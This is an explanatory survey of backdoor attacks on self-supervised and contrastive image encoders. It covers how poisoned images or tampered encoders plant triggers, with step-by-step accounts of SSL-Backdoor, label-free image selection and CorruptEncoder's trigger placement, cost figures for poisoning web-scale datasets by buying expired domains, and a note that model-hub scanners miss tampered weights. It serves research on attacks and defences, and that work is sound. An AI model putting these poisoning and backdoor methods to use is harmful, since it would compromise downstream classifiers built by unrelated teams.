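# Backdoor attacks on self-supervised and contrastive image encoders

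## How image encoders are trained without labels and where an attacker can enter

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called the image's embedding. ResNet-50, a common encoder, outputs 2,048 numbers per image. The individual numbers need not mean anything to a person, but similar images get similar embeddings, so photographs of two different lorries end up much closer together than photographs of a lorry and a goose. A classifier that sorts photographs into ten kinds can therefore be trained on embeddings with far fewer labelled examples than it would need if trained on pixels.

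Training a good encoder takes many images and a lot of computing, so most people reuse encoders that a few organisations publish. *BackdoorIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in such encoders, gives cost as the reason most users rely on third-party encoders of uncertain provenance. The same encoder may be used in a traffic-sign reader and a pathology tool built by unrelated teams. Each team trains its own downstream classifier, meaning a classifier that works on the embeddings of an encoder somebody else made.

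A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model. The model works normally on ordinary images but gives the attacker's chosen output on images that contain a particular pattern, called the trigger. An encoder outputs embeddings rather than classes, so a backdoored encoder gives images with the trigger embeddings close to those of real images from one class, the target class. A downstream classifier then assigns the triggered images to that class, and the attacker never needs to access the classifier. The attacker can plant the backdoor by putting altered images in the encoder's training data or by modifying a copy of a trained encoder.

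### Learning from two views of one image

Self-supervised learning trains a network on unlabelled data, using a task made from the data itself. In contrastive learning, the most studied form for images, the task is to recognise when two altered images come from the same photograph. The standard example is SimCLR, a deliberately simple method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020).

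1. Draw a batch of N images and make two views of each. A view is a random crop, resized to the original dimensions, with randomly distorted colours and some random blur. The batch now holds 2N views.
2. Run every view through the encoder, which gives an embedding *h*.
3. Run *h* through a small second network, the projection head, which gives a shorter list *z* of 128 numbers.
4. Compute the contrastive loss on the *z*'s and adjust both networks to reduce it.

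For two views *i* and *j* of the same image (a positive pair) the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The denominator sums over all the other views in the batch, which are the partner *j* and the 2(N−1) views of other images that serve as negatives. The temperature τ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the fraction. The fraction can be read as the probability of picking the right partner out of the batch, and the loss is small when that probability is close to 1.

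A batch of two images gives four views, so each view has one partner and two negatives. Suppose the similarity to the partner is 0.9, the similarities to the negatives are 0.1 and 0.0, and the temperature is 0.5. The three exponentials are e^1.8 ≈ 6.05, e^0.2 ≈ 1.22 and e^0 = 1. The fraction is 6.05/8.27 ≈ 0.73, and the loss is about 0.31. If the first negative becomes a look-alike with similarity 0.8, the fraction drops to 0.50 and the loss rises to about 0.69. At a temperature of 0.1, the losses in the same two cases are roughly 0.0005 and 0.31, so almost all of the gradient comes from the look-alike. Chen and colleagues got their best encoder at 0.1 among the temperatures they compared. They also used far more negatives, with a batch of 8,192 images supplying 16,382 for each positive pair.

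After training, developers discard the projection head and keep the encoder, so users get the encoder's output *h*, not the head's output *z*. The loss pushes *z* to ignore whatever the random alterations change, so *z* loses information that *h* keeps. A small classifier trained to tell which of four rotations an image had undergone was right 67.6% of the time from *h* and 25.6% from *z*. Guessing would give 25%.

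In the SimCLR settings that *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021) lists, a random crop covers between 8% and 100% of the image, with an aspect ratio between 3/4 and 4/3. Two views of a dog on a lawn may show the whole scene and an ear, or the head and a patch of grass, with no pixel in common. To make such views agree, the encoder has to learn similar representations for things that tend to occur in the same picture. Chen and colleagues noticed that most crops of one photograph share its colour distribution, so a network could match views by colour histogram and learn little else. They found that colour distortion was necessary to prevent this. The encoder learns whatever grouping the views make easy, so an attacker who can put a conspicuous pattern into the training images has some influence over that grouping.

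Other methods change parts of this recipe. MoCo keeps the contrastive loss but takes its negatives from a stored queue of embeddings from earlier batches, so it can use smaller batches. BYOL uses no negatives. It has two networks of the same design, an online network and a target network (*Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning Using Lightweight Architectures*, 2021). Training moves the online network's output for one view towards the target network's output for the other, and the target network slowly follows the online one. Masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden parts of an image instead of comparing views. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) attacked several of these methods by pasting a patch onto training images of the target class. They also distinguish SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL, which pull two views of an image together,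 from masked autoencoders, which do not.

### The linear probe and the measures of success

The simplest downstream classifier is a linear probe. The user freezes the encoder, computes the embeddings of some labelled images, and trains a single linear layer on them. For each class, the layer computes a score by multiplying the embedding by that class's weights and adding its offset, then predicts the class with the highest score. With 2,048-number embeddings and ten classes, the layer has 20,490 adjustable numbers, compared with about 24 million in the encoder. Chen and colleagues reported in 2020 that a linear probe on their widest SimCLR encoder classified 76.5% of ImageNet test images correctly, matching an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on labels from the start. In 2026, *BackdoorIDS* described self-supervised training, with or without captions, as the dominant way to build general-purpose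 vision models.

Freezing the encoder also helps an attacker, because its 24 million weights stay unchanged. Some users train a slightly deeper classifier on the frozen embeddings. Others fine-tune the encoder itself, which may weaken a planted behaviour.

The usual measures follow the definitions in *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021). This attack fine-tunes a trained encoder until it encodes triggered images much like a reference image, which the attacker picks from the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that a downstream classifier built on the clean encoder gets right. Backdoored accuracy is the same share for a classifier built on the backdoored encoder, and a careful attacker wants the two to match. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the classifier built on the backdoored encoder assigns to the target class.

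That last figure should be compared with a baseline, because some triggered images would be classified as the target class anyway. Jia and colleagues measure this by repeating the count with a classifier built on the clean encoder. Across their six combinations of datasets, the baseline ranges from 1.67% on GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 categories, to 46.11% on SVHN, a set of house-number digits. The target class for SVHN was the digit one, which is also the most common digit in the set. The attack reached 95.04% on GTSRB and 97.64% on SVHN, so it added about 93 points to the baseline on the traffic signs and about 52 on the digits.

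Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, use a stricter measure, the flip rate. It is the share of test images from non-target classes that the classifier assigns to a non-target class without the trigger and to the target class with it. The flip rate and the conventional success rate can differ greatly when there are few classes. Jin and colleagues reran an older method, Latent Backdoor, against a ResNet-50 on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images labelled tumour or no tumour. The attack hardly worked, with a flip rate of 1.89%, yet its conventional success rate was 57.02%. Saha and colleagues report neither measure. They count false positives, the images that a classifier wrongly assigns to the target class, and compare the number with that for a clean encoder. This gives an adequate baseline but makes their figures hard to compare with those of other papers.

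### The two positions an attacker can take

Saha and colleagues consider an attacker who posts altered images on the web, hoping that a script will collect them for a training set. Researchers usually measure this attacker's strength by the poisoning ratio, the share of training images that the attacker has altered or added. Jia and colleagues consider an attacker who supplies a finished encoder. This attacker may be the organisation that trained the encoder, or a third party who downloads a clean one, plants a backdoor and publishes the result, for instance on GitHub.

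| | Poisoner of unlabelled data | Supplier or republisher of an encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Controls | Some of the training images, usually a very small share | Every weight of the encoder it releases, and the trigger |
| Knows | Need not know the network design, the optimiser or the training settings | The whole clean encoder; a supplier also has the original training images, a republisher may not |
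| Has to obtain | Images of the target class, and a place from which a dataset builder will collect them | A shadow dataset (unlabelled images for the fine-tuning) and one or more reference images |
| Cannot touch | The encoder's training run, the downstream classifiers and their labelled data | The downstream classifiers and their labelled data |
| Reaches | Whoever trains on the collected images, and the users of the resulting encoders | Whoever takes the encoder from this source |

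An attacker who supplies the encoder is in a much stronger position, but has to get people to download it. Jia and colleagues state that their attack does not affect users who get their encoder from a trustworthy source. The supplier also has to do more if users are likely to retrain the entire encoder on their own images. In the attack by Jin and colleagues, the supplier has to guess the kind of task in advance and collect a small labelled set to match, such as public chest X-rays for an attack on pneumonia detection, but needs none of the victim's own data.

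### How reachable each position is

An attacker must first get altered images into a dataset that somebody will use. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that this could be done cheaply. The largest image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately, sometimes years after the list was published. Some of the domains expire in the meantime, and anyone who buys one can choose which images later users download from it. At 2022–23 prices, $60 a year bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of it, or at least 0.12% of the smaller Conceptual 12M. New lists are also vulnerable because they take so long to collect that some domains expire before release. On the day COYO-700M came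 out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that anyone could have bought for under $1,000.

The attack only matters if people still download images from these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains per dataset, returned an error message to every request, and logged the internet address that sent it. They counted a download only when a single address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled for that dataset, including some from all six domains. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

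It is less certain whether the share of a dataset that an attacker can buy is large enough to plant a trigger. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it with OpenCLIP, an open version of OpenAI's CLIP, which learns from images together with their captions. In 60% of cases, the model misclassified one particular image as they had intended. That experiment involved no trigger, and it relied on captions that already named the desired class, which an encoder trained on images alone does not use. When Saha and colleagues lowered their poisoning ratio to 0.05%, about 65 images in their dataset, their patch attack had almost no effect. The same ratio in LAION-400M would be about 200,000 images, roughly what a thousand dollars buys. They suspect that a few hundred altered images might be enough in a larger dataset, which would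 make the number of images matter more than the ratio, but they did not test this.

Some dataset maintainers have since made it harder to poison their data by buying domains. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted the check that Carlini and colleagues proposed, a cryptographic fingerprint of each image that exposes any change. Three more web-scale datasets, released in 2023 after the first version of the paper, lacked these fingerprints. An attacker can still post images online without buying domains, though without knowing whether anyone will collect them.

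Evidence for the second position comes from model hubs, the websites where people share trained models. Anyone can upload to them, and attackers have done so. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that investigators had already identified numerous malicious repositories on Hugging Face, the best-known hub. These repositories exploited pickle, a file format that can run code when a user opens the file. Hugging Face responded with a scanner, and *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes Hugging Face as the only major hub with built-in scanners. Such uploads have continued. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) found four more pieces of real-world malware, which were reported to Hugging Face's security staff.

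These cases all involve malicious code, so they show that attackers publish tampered models but not whether anyone has published one with a learned trigger. A backdoored encoder would probably pass Hugging Face's checks more easily than malicious code, because its weights are ordinary numbers in an ordinary file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) says those checks cover malware signatures, unsafe file loading, suspicious model formats and vulnerable binaries, and reports that a deliberately tampered language model passed them without a warning. None of these checks runs an encoder on images and examines the embeddings.

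Nobody appears to have publicly documented a backdoored image encoder that an attacker deliberately put into circulation. Carlini and colleagues looked for poisoned data by searching two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different images. In Conceptual Captions (CC3M), a set of about three million captioned images, they found one such domain, and its new owner was a speculator who answered every image request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they found nothing malicious among the few thousand domains they sampled. This kind of search could not catch a poisoner who posted images on their own site from the start.

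The one known backdoor in a public encoder appears to be accidental. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) ranked the images in CC3M by how far their embeddings lay from their neighbours', and the researchers inspected the most extreme ones by hand. They found 798 near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption, making up about 0.03% of the dataset. They suspected that models trained on such data had learned the picture as a trigger. To check, they searched for the pattern that most reliably produces the suspected output in two models: a CLIP model they had trained on CC3M, and a ResNet-50 that the OpenCLIP project had trained on Conceptual 12M and released publicly. When they added the recovered patterns to ImageNet test images, the attack success rates were 92.38% and 98.92%, respectively. These rates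 alone don't establish a backdoor, because an optimised pattern can also fool a clean network. The better evidence is that the researchers recognised the birthday cake in the patterns from both models, which makes it likely that a picture repeated by chance had created the backdoor.

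## Poisoning by adding a patch to images of the target class

The birthday-cake backdoor probably arose because one picture recurred in the data. An attacker can deliberately create similar repetition by pasting the same small patch onto many images of one class. Saha and colleagues tested this attack in 2021, and later papers call it SSL-Backdoor.

### How the attack works

Saha and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It has about 127,000 training images (roughly 1,300 per class) and 5,000 validation images (50 per class).

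1. The attacker makes a trigger by enlarging a random 4×4 grid of coloured pixels to 50×50 pixels. The result is a blurry multicoloured square that covers about 5% of an image.
2. The attacker chooses a target class, for example Rottweiler, and pastes the square at a random position on half of its images. That is about 650 images, a poisoning ratio of 0.5%.
3. The victim trains an encoder on the whole collection. With MoCo v2 and a small ResNet-18 network, this took about 12 hours on two graphics cards.
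4. The victim freezes the encoder and trains a linear probe on 1% of the images with their labels, about 13 per class. None of these images contains the patch.
5. To measure the effect, the researchers paste the patch onto every validation image and count the false positives for the target class.

The 99 other classes have 4,950 validation images in total, so the attack success rate is the number of false positives divided by 4,950. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues use this conversion in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2023). The table applies it to the 2021 counts, which are averages over ten pairs of target class and patch.

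| Training method | False positives on triggered images, clean encoder | False positives on triggered images, backdoored encoder | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 29% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 17% |
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 9% |
| Masked autoencoder | 13 | 82 | 2% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 1% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 1% |

MSF compares two views of an image, as BYOL and MoCo v2 do, but it also pulls a view towards the nearest neighbours of the other view. RotNet and Jigsaw are older methods that don't compare views. RotNet trains the network to recognise how far an image is rotated, and Jigsaw trains it to put an image's shuffled tiles back in order. The patch had almost no effect on either method, but both are also poor encoders. A probe on them classified only about 20% of ordinary images correctly, against 50% for MoCo v2 and 60% for BYOL.

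A user would not notice the backdoor on ordinary images. With MoCo v2, accuracy was 49.9% for the clean encoder and 50.1% for the backdoored one. With BYOL, it was 60.0% and 61.6%.

The ten pairs varied widely around these averages. With BYOL, the patch caused 3,682 images (74%) to be classified as "gas mask" but only 289 (6%) as "vacuum cleaner". With MoCo v2, the count ranged from 1,480 images (30%) for "tabby cat" to 96 (2%) for "pickup truck". Each class had its own patch, so these results don't show whether the class or the patch caused the differences.

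The number of false positives can also understate the damage. When the target was Rottweiler and the method MSF, the probe assigned only 14 triggered images to Rottweiler, but its accuracy on triggered images fell to 38.8%, from 53.9% with a clean encoder. Many images must have been assigned to other wrong classes, perhaps similar ones. On the full ImageNet, a patch aimed at Rottweiler also caused many images to be classified as Doberman and other dog breeds.

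The low figure for masked autoencoders is harder to interpret. Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole encoder in this case, because a linear probe on 1% of the labels worked badly, and they also used a larger network, ViT-B. Tejankar and colleagues pointed out that either change might have weakened the backdoor. Their own experiments allow a closer comparison, since they fine-tuned the same network after each kind of training. A backdoored ViT-B trained with MoCo-v3, a newer version of MoCo, averaged 686 false positives, while a backdoored masked autoencoder averaged 98 over four of the ten target classes. Masked autoencoders therefore seem less vulnerable to this patch, although the two averages cover different sets of classes.

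### Later measurements of the same attack

SSL-Backdoor soon became known as a weak attack. Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, reported a success rate of 2% or less on ImageNet-100. That is far below the attack's 2021 averages for all three methods that compare views, and matches only the least successful target classes for MoCo v2. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, reran the attack with MoCo v2, got 5.5%, and described this as consistent with the original counts. A rate below 10% is a fair summary for MoCo v2, but the original rates for BYOL and MSF were well above that.

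Li and colleagues also ran the attack themselves on images shrunk to 64×64 pixels, with a poisoning ratio of 1%. It succeeded on 10.2% of images with SimCLR, 7.6% with BYOL and 5.5% with SimSiam, a simpler relative of BYOL. When they always put the patch in the lower right corner, the rate fell to between 1.1% and 1.3%, about the same as random guessing. They attribute this to random cropping, which often removes or distorts the patch.

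Two later reruns measured much higher attack success rates. Tejankar and colleagues used the same ten pairs of class and patch, again at a 0.5% poisoning ratio, and got 14.2% with MoCo v2 and 42.0% with BYOL. They got 34.5% with MoCo-v3 and ViT-B. *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reported 50.9% with MoCo v2, 70.2% with BYOL, 51.2% with SimSiam and 33.9% with SimCLR, using the same poisoning ratio, patch size and ResNet-18 network as the 2021 experiments.

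The measured success rate for MoCo v2 at full image size ranges from 5.5% to 50.9%. Some of the gap may come from the quality of the encoders and probes. In the 2025 run, the probe on the poisoned MoCo v2 encoder classified 67.9% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 50.1% in 2021. More labels for the probe would explain little of the gap, since false positives rose only from 461 to 606 when Saha and colleagues used 10% of the labels. The choice of target class could explain more, because the ten original pairs differed so much. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. The older figures are not a good reason to dismiss the attack, since the newest ones are five times as high for MoCo v2.

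Chen, Gui and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier, with labels, on the same poisoned images. Its attack success rate on ImageNet-100 was 24.8%, lower than for any of the four self-supervised methods. The patched images are correctly labeled, so a classifier can learn their class without relying on the patch. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes, the classifier's rate was 80.9%, higher than the 40.1% to 69.2% for the self-supervised methods. These results don't support a general claim that training without labels makes this attack easier.

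### How many images the attacker needs

Saha and colleagues varied the poisoning ratio for MoCo v2. At 1%, which means patching every image of the target class, the average number of false positives rose to 1,683, a success rate of 34%. Halving the number of patched images reduced the average by almost three quarters, to 461. At 0.05%, the attack had almost no effect.

Patching more images also seems to help the attack more than putting more patches on each image. With MoCo-v3 and ViT-B, Tejankar and colleagues counted 1,709 false positives at a poisoning ratio of 0.5%. Pasting five patches on each image instead of one covered about a quarter of its area and raised the count to 1,997. Patching twice as many images raised it to 2,536.

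The number of patched images may matter more than their share of the data. On the full ImageNet, patching all 1,300 images of one class, just 0.1% of the data, raised the number of false positives from 52 to 1,013, though that is only 2% of the images that could have been misclassified. This result gives some support to that idea, but it covers only one target class and one training method.

### Why the encoder links the patch to the class

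Saha and colleagues think the attack works because the patch is rigid. Two crops of a Rottweiler may have little in common, but the patch looks nearly the same in every crop that contains it. When both views include the patch, the encoder can easily give them similar embeddings by recognising it, so it learns to detect the patch. The patch occurs only on Rottweilers, so the encoder treats it as another typical feature of Rottweilers. At test time, this feature can be strong enough to outweigh everything else in the picture.

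A two-dimensional plot of the embeddings fits this account. Saha and colleagues found that triggered images lay close to the target class for the backdoored encoder but were scattered among all the classes for the clean one.

They also tested patches that weren't tied to one class. They pasted the patch onto 5% of the training images, about 6,500, chosen at random from all classes. This is ten times as many images as in the main attack, but accuracy on triggered images fell by only 5 points on average, from 46.6% to 41.7%. Most of that drop came from one of the five patches, which lowered accuracy by 16 points, while the other four lowered it by about 4 points or less.

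Another possible explanation is that the link forms when one view contains the patch and the other does not, because the encoder then has to give similar embeddings to a view with the patch and a view of a plain Rottweiler. Saha and colleagues tested this with MoCo v2, which processes the two views of an image in separate branches. They gave the patched image to one branch, picked at random, and the original to the other, so the patch never appeared in both views. This produced 52 false positives, compared with 461 for the normal attack and 23 for a clean encoder. They also tried adding patched images from random classes, with the patch available to both branches, so that the encoder could learn to detect the patch. This produced 47 false positives.

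The control shows that pairs with the patch in only one view are not enough to plant the backdoor by themselves, but they may still contribute to the normal attack. In the control, every pair from the target class consists of a dog with the patch and the same dog without it. The encoder can match them by ignoring the patch, much as it learns to ignore changes in colour, so the training may work against the backdoor.

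Zhang and colleagues build their stronger attack on the opposite idea, that one crop should show only the trigger and the other only the object. The two positions may be compatible. In SSL-Backdoor the patch sits on or beside the dog, and most crops that contain the patch probably also show some of the dog. The encoder can then match the two views by their dog features, which reduces the need to link the patch to those features.

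Chen, Gui and colleagues offer another reason why the attack often fails. The patch pulls the embedding of a panda picture towards the Rottweilers, but the panda is still visible, and the encoder has learned to represent pandas well, so the panda's features pull the embedding elsewhere. In SSL-Backdoor, the encoder sees the patch only on images of the target class, so it never learns to disregard the rest of a patched picture. To test this, they controlled the training and directly matched patched images of arbitrary content with images of the target class. The success rate was above 96% for all four methods on ImageNet-100. This supports their explanation, but an attacker who can only alter data cannot match images directly, so the experiment does not show what poisoning can achieve.

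### Choosing which images to patch without labels

SSL-Backdoor requires the attacker to find several hundred images of one class. This is easy for a class such as Rottweilers but may be hard for specialist data. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CEM500K, a collection of 500,000 unlabeled electron microscopy images of cells. Someone who offers an unofficial download of such a dataset can alter any image in it, but may not have the expertise to tell what the images show.

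The untargeted experiment above suggests that patching random images hardly works. The attacker needs a group of images that mostly belong to one class, whatever that class is. Wang and colleagues measure how well a group meets this requirement with the class consistency rate, the share of the selected images that belong to their most common class. They propose two ways to find such a group. Both begin by computing embeddings of all the images with an ordinary self-supervised encoder, which the attacker can download or train.

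The first way is to cluster the embeddings with K-means, which divides points into K groups. On CIFAR-10, the clusters ranged from about 2,000 to more than 10,000 images, and the larger ones tended to mix more classes. The attacker therefore patches a random selection of images from the smallest cluster that has enough of them. The results vary because K-means depends on its random starting point. Most runs gave a fairly pure group, but in some only about 20% of the images shared a class, which is little better than the 10% from random selection.

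The second way, contrastive selection, avoids this randomness. Suppose the attacker wants to patch M images. For each image *x* in the dataset, the attacker computes a score:

$$s(x) = \sum_{x^+ \in P_x} f(x)^\top f(x^+) \;-\; \sum_{x' \in N_x} f(x)^\top f(x')$$

Here *f(x)* is the embedding of *x*, and the product of two embeddings measures their similarity. P_x contains the M images most similar to *x*, including *x* itself, and N_x contains the next M most similar. The attacker finds the image with the highest score and adds the patch to that image and its M−1 nearest neighbours.

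The score is high for a tight group with a gap around it. Take M = 2 and an image whose similarities to itself and its three nearest neighbours are 1, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. Its score is 1.9 − 0.5 = 1.4. An image in a dense crowd might have similarities of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.9, which gives 1.95 − 1.8 = 0.15. The first sum alone is higher for the second image, but patching a group around that image would leave out others that are almost as similar.

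Wang and colleagues derive the score from information theory. Patching some images gives the dataset a new feature, the presence of the patch, and they argue that an encoder learns this feature most easily if it is highly informative about the rest of the image. The attacker therefore wants to maximise the information gain H(X) − H(X|S), where H(X) is the uncertainty about an image X and H(X|S) is the uncertainty that remains once one knows S, which records whether the image has the patch. The information gain is impractical to compute for real images, so the score serves as a substitute.

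Both terms of the score are necessary on ImageNet-100. With both, 99.7% of the selected images came from one class, and the attack success rate with SimCLR was 74.5%. With only the first term, 38.8% of the images came from one class and the success rate was 1.8%. With only the second, 44.4% came from one class and the success rate was 3.3%.

The table compares attack success rates for the three ways of choosing images. The poisoning ratio was 0.6% on ImageNet-100 and 6% on CIFAR-10, each roughly 60% of the size of one class.

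| Training method | ImageNet-100: random | ImageNet-100: clustering | ImageNet-100: contrastive | CIFAR-10: random | CIFAR-10: clustering | CIFAR-10: contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 1.2% | 40.3% | 74.5% | 14.9% | 98.8% | 88.2% |
| MoCo v2 | 0.9% | 12.3% | 50.4% | 9.0% | 44.0% | 62.1% |
| BYOL | 6.5% | 23.7% | 72.4% | 6.1% | 47.9% | 41.4% |
| Barlow Twins | 0.9% | 19.8% | 73.9% | 12.2% | 19.7% | 44.3% |

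Contrastive selection is clearly better on ImageNet-100, but the results on CIFAR-10 are mixed. The clustering figures for CIFAR-10 come from a run in which K-means did well, with a class consistency rate of 86.9%, so an attacker who runs K-means once might get much worse results.

Success is also defined more weakly here than in SSL-Backdoor. The attacker doesn't know which classes exist, so they can't choose a target class. Wang and colleagues instead treat the class that receives the most triggered images as the target. A successful attack therefore shows only that the attacker can make a downstream classifier fail in a consistent way.

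Otherwise, the lack of labels weakens the attack surprisingly little. Wang and colleagues used the true labels to pick all the patched images from the same class that contrastive selection had found. With SimCLR on ImageNet-100, the success rate was 75.0% with labels and 74.5% without. On CIFAR-10 the gap was larger, at 95.3% with labels and 88.2% without. When they used labels to pick images from the class that clustering had found on ImageNet-100, the success rate was only 53.5%, even though every patched image belonged to that class. So contrastive selection beat clustering on ImageNet-100 partly because it happened to pick a class that is easier to attack.

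The attacker doesn't need to know the victim's training method. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used encoders trained with four methods to select images, then attacked SimCLR each time. With contrastive selection, the attack succeeded on 86.5% to 97.2% of images for three of the four methods. For the fourth, Barlow Twins, only 65.4% of the selected images shared a class, and the success rate dropped to 59.2%. Once an encoder is trained, selection takes about ten seconds on one graphics card.

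Both test datasets contain photographs that people had already sorted into equally large classes of objects, which makes tight, pure groups easier to find. Wang and colleagues did not test the attack on CEM500K or any other unlabeled collection, where the groups may be less distinct. Their attacker also needs a copy of the entire dataset to compare the images, so the method suits someone who redistributes a dataset better than someone who posts a few images online.

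## Poisoned composite images that exploit random cropping

SSL-Backdoor puts the trigger patch on a picture of the target class, so the encoder can match two crops of that picture by the object alone. An attacker can avoid this by building an image in which the object and the trigger are far apart, so that random cropping sometimes puts the object in one view and the trigger in the other. Contrastive training pulls together the embeddings of views from the same image, so the encoder ends up placing any picture containing the trigger close to the target class.

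### Joining two pictures in one image

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) first used this idea for an attack without a trigger. The attacker picks one image, such as a photograph of a certain stop sign, and wants downstream classifiers to classify it as a speed limit sign. The attacker joins this image to a reference image from the target class, side by side or one above the other, and shrinks the result to the normal size. The attacker then adds many such composites, made with different reference images, to the training data.

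Liu and colleagues describe the attacker's problem as two nested optimisations. The attacker wants to maximise the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of the chosen image and the reference images. That similarity depends on an encoder that the victim trains out of the attacker's sight, so the attacker cannot compute how changing the poisoned images would affect it. Composites avoid this problem because the victim already trains the encoder to produce similar embeddings for two crops of one image. With 500 composites added to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the average similarity rose from 0.183 to 0.689.

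Liu and colleagues ran ten trials per setting, each with a randomly chosen image and target class. The attack succeeded in eight trials on STL-10 (everyday objects in ten classes), nine on a set of faces with and without masks, and five on EuroSAT (satellite pictures). Ten trials give only a rough estimate, but two gradient-based and blending attacks that they adapted from other kinds of training did worse on all three sets. On STL-10, using a single arrangement of the two pictures instead of all four reduced the number of successes to between four and six.

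The same paper extends the method to a backdoor. The attacker pastes a trigger onto images from other classes and joins each one to a reference image. Liu and colleagues used 50 reference images of airplanes, 500 images from other classes, a 10×10 patch of random pixels and a poisoning ratio of 1%. The downstream classifier for STL-10 then assigned 96.54% of triggered test images to "airplane".

Later papers report very different success rates for PoisonedEncoder on ImageNet-100, apparently because they tested different versions. Li and colleagues measured 1.0% to 1.4%, no better than the 1.4% to 1.6% they got with clean encoders. They explain that the attack targets specific inputs, so it cannot generalise to every image with a trigger. Zhang and colleagues measured 76.7% with half the poisoning ratio, but they tested the backdoor version, which used the same patch trigger as their own attack.

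The two groups also used different training methods and image sizes. Li and colleagues shrank the images to 64×64 pixels, and their clean encoders reached only 41% to 45% accuracy, against 69% for Zhang and colleagues. These differences may explain some of the gap, but if an attack never trained the encoder on a general trigger, its success rate should match that of a clean encoder. The 1% figure is therefore not evidence that composites fail as backdoors.

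### How CorruptEncoder places the object and the trigger

Joining whole pictures repeats the same backgrounds when the attacker has few reference images. If a dog stands on the same lawn in hundreds of composites, the encoder may link the trigger to the lawn. The CorruptEncoder attack (Zhang et al., 2024) avoids this by cutting the object out of its picture.

1. The attacker collects a few images of the target class, three in the main experiments, and traces the outline of the object in each by hand.
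2. For each poisoned image, the attacker draws one of these objects and a random background from Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, and rescales or crops the background to a chosen size.
3. The attacker pastes the object and the trigger into the background without letting them overlap. The object goes to the left, right, top or bottom of the trigger, at random.
4. The attacker adds the finished images to the training data. The main experiments used 650 of them, a poisoning ratio of 0.5%.

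The success of the attack should depend on how often the two crops separate the object from the trigger. Zhang and colleagues calculate this for square crops with side *s*. Let p₁(s) be the probability that a crop lies entirely inside the object, and p₂(s) the probability that a crop contains the whole trigger and touches no part of the object. The conditions differ because a piece of a dog still looks like a dog, whereas the encoder needs the whole trigger to learn it. If *s* is equally likely to take any value up to S, the shorter side of the background, the probability that the first crop shows only the object and the second shows the trigger without the object is

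$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Two theorems give the layout that maximises *p*. According to Theorem 1, for a background of any given size, the object belongs in a corner and the trigger in the centre of the rectangle that the object leaves free. According to Theorem 2, when the object and trigger are side by side, the background should be exactly as high as the object, whatever the background's width. When one is above the other, the background should be exactly as wide as the object. Extra space in that direction lowers *p* because more crops miss the object or the trigger.

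Zhang and colleagues found no formula for the optimal value of the other dimension, so they computed *p* numerically. It was highest when that dimension was about twice the size of the object.

As an example of where these probabilities come from, a 100×100-pixel object sits in the left half of a background 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and the trigger is 40×40 pixels. The free rectangle is the right half, and centring the trigger there puts its upper left corner at (130, 30).

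The upper left corner of a crop with side 70 can be anywhere from 0 to 130 across and from 0 to 30 down, an area of 130 × 30 = 3,900. The crop lies inside the object if its corner is between 0 and 30 in both directions, an area of 900. It contains the trigger and avoids the object if its corner is between 100 and 130 across and between 0 and 30 down, also an area of 900. Each crop succeeds with probability 900/3,900 ≈ 0.23, and both succeed with probability of about 0.05.

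A crop with side 50 has 150 × 50 = 7,500 possible positions. It falls inside the object more often, with probability 2,500/7,500 ≈ 0.33, but it contains the whole trigger only if it starts between 120 and 130 across and between 20 and 30 down, which has probability 100/7,500 ≈ 0.013. The pair therefore succeeds with probability of about 0.004. Crops close to 100 pixels wide also rarely succeed, because they have almost no room to move inside either half.

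Averaged over all sizes, *p* is about 0.011 in this example. If the background were only 150 pixels wide, *p* would fall to about 0.0001, because few crops could hold the trigger and miss the object. At 300 pixels, *p* would be about 0.005, because both targets would take up a smaller share of the image. With 650 poisoned images and the 200 epochs that Zhang and colleagues used for MoCo v2, a *p* of 0.011 gives about 1,400 of the desired pairs, and as many again with the two crops in the opposite order.

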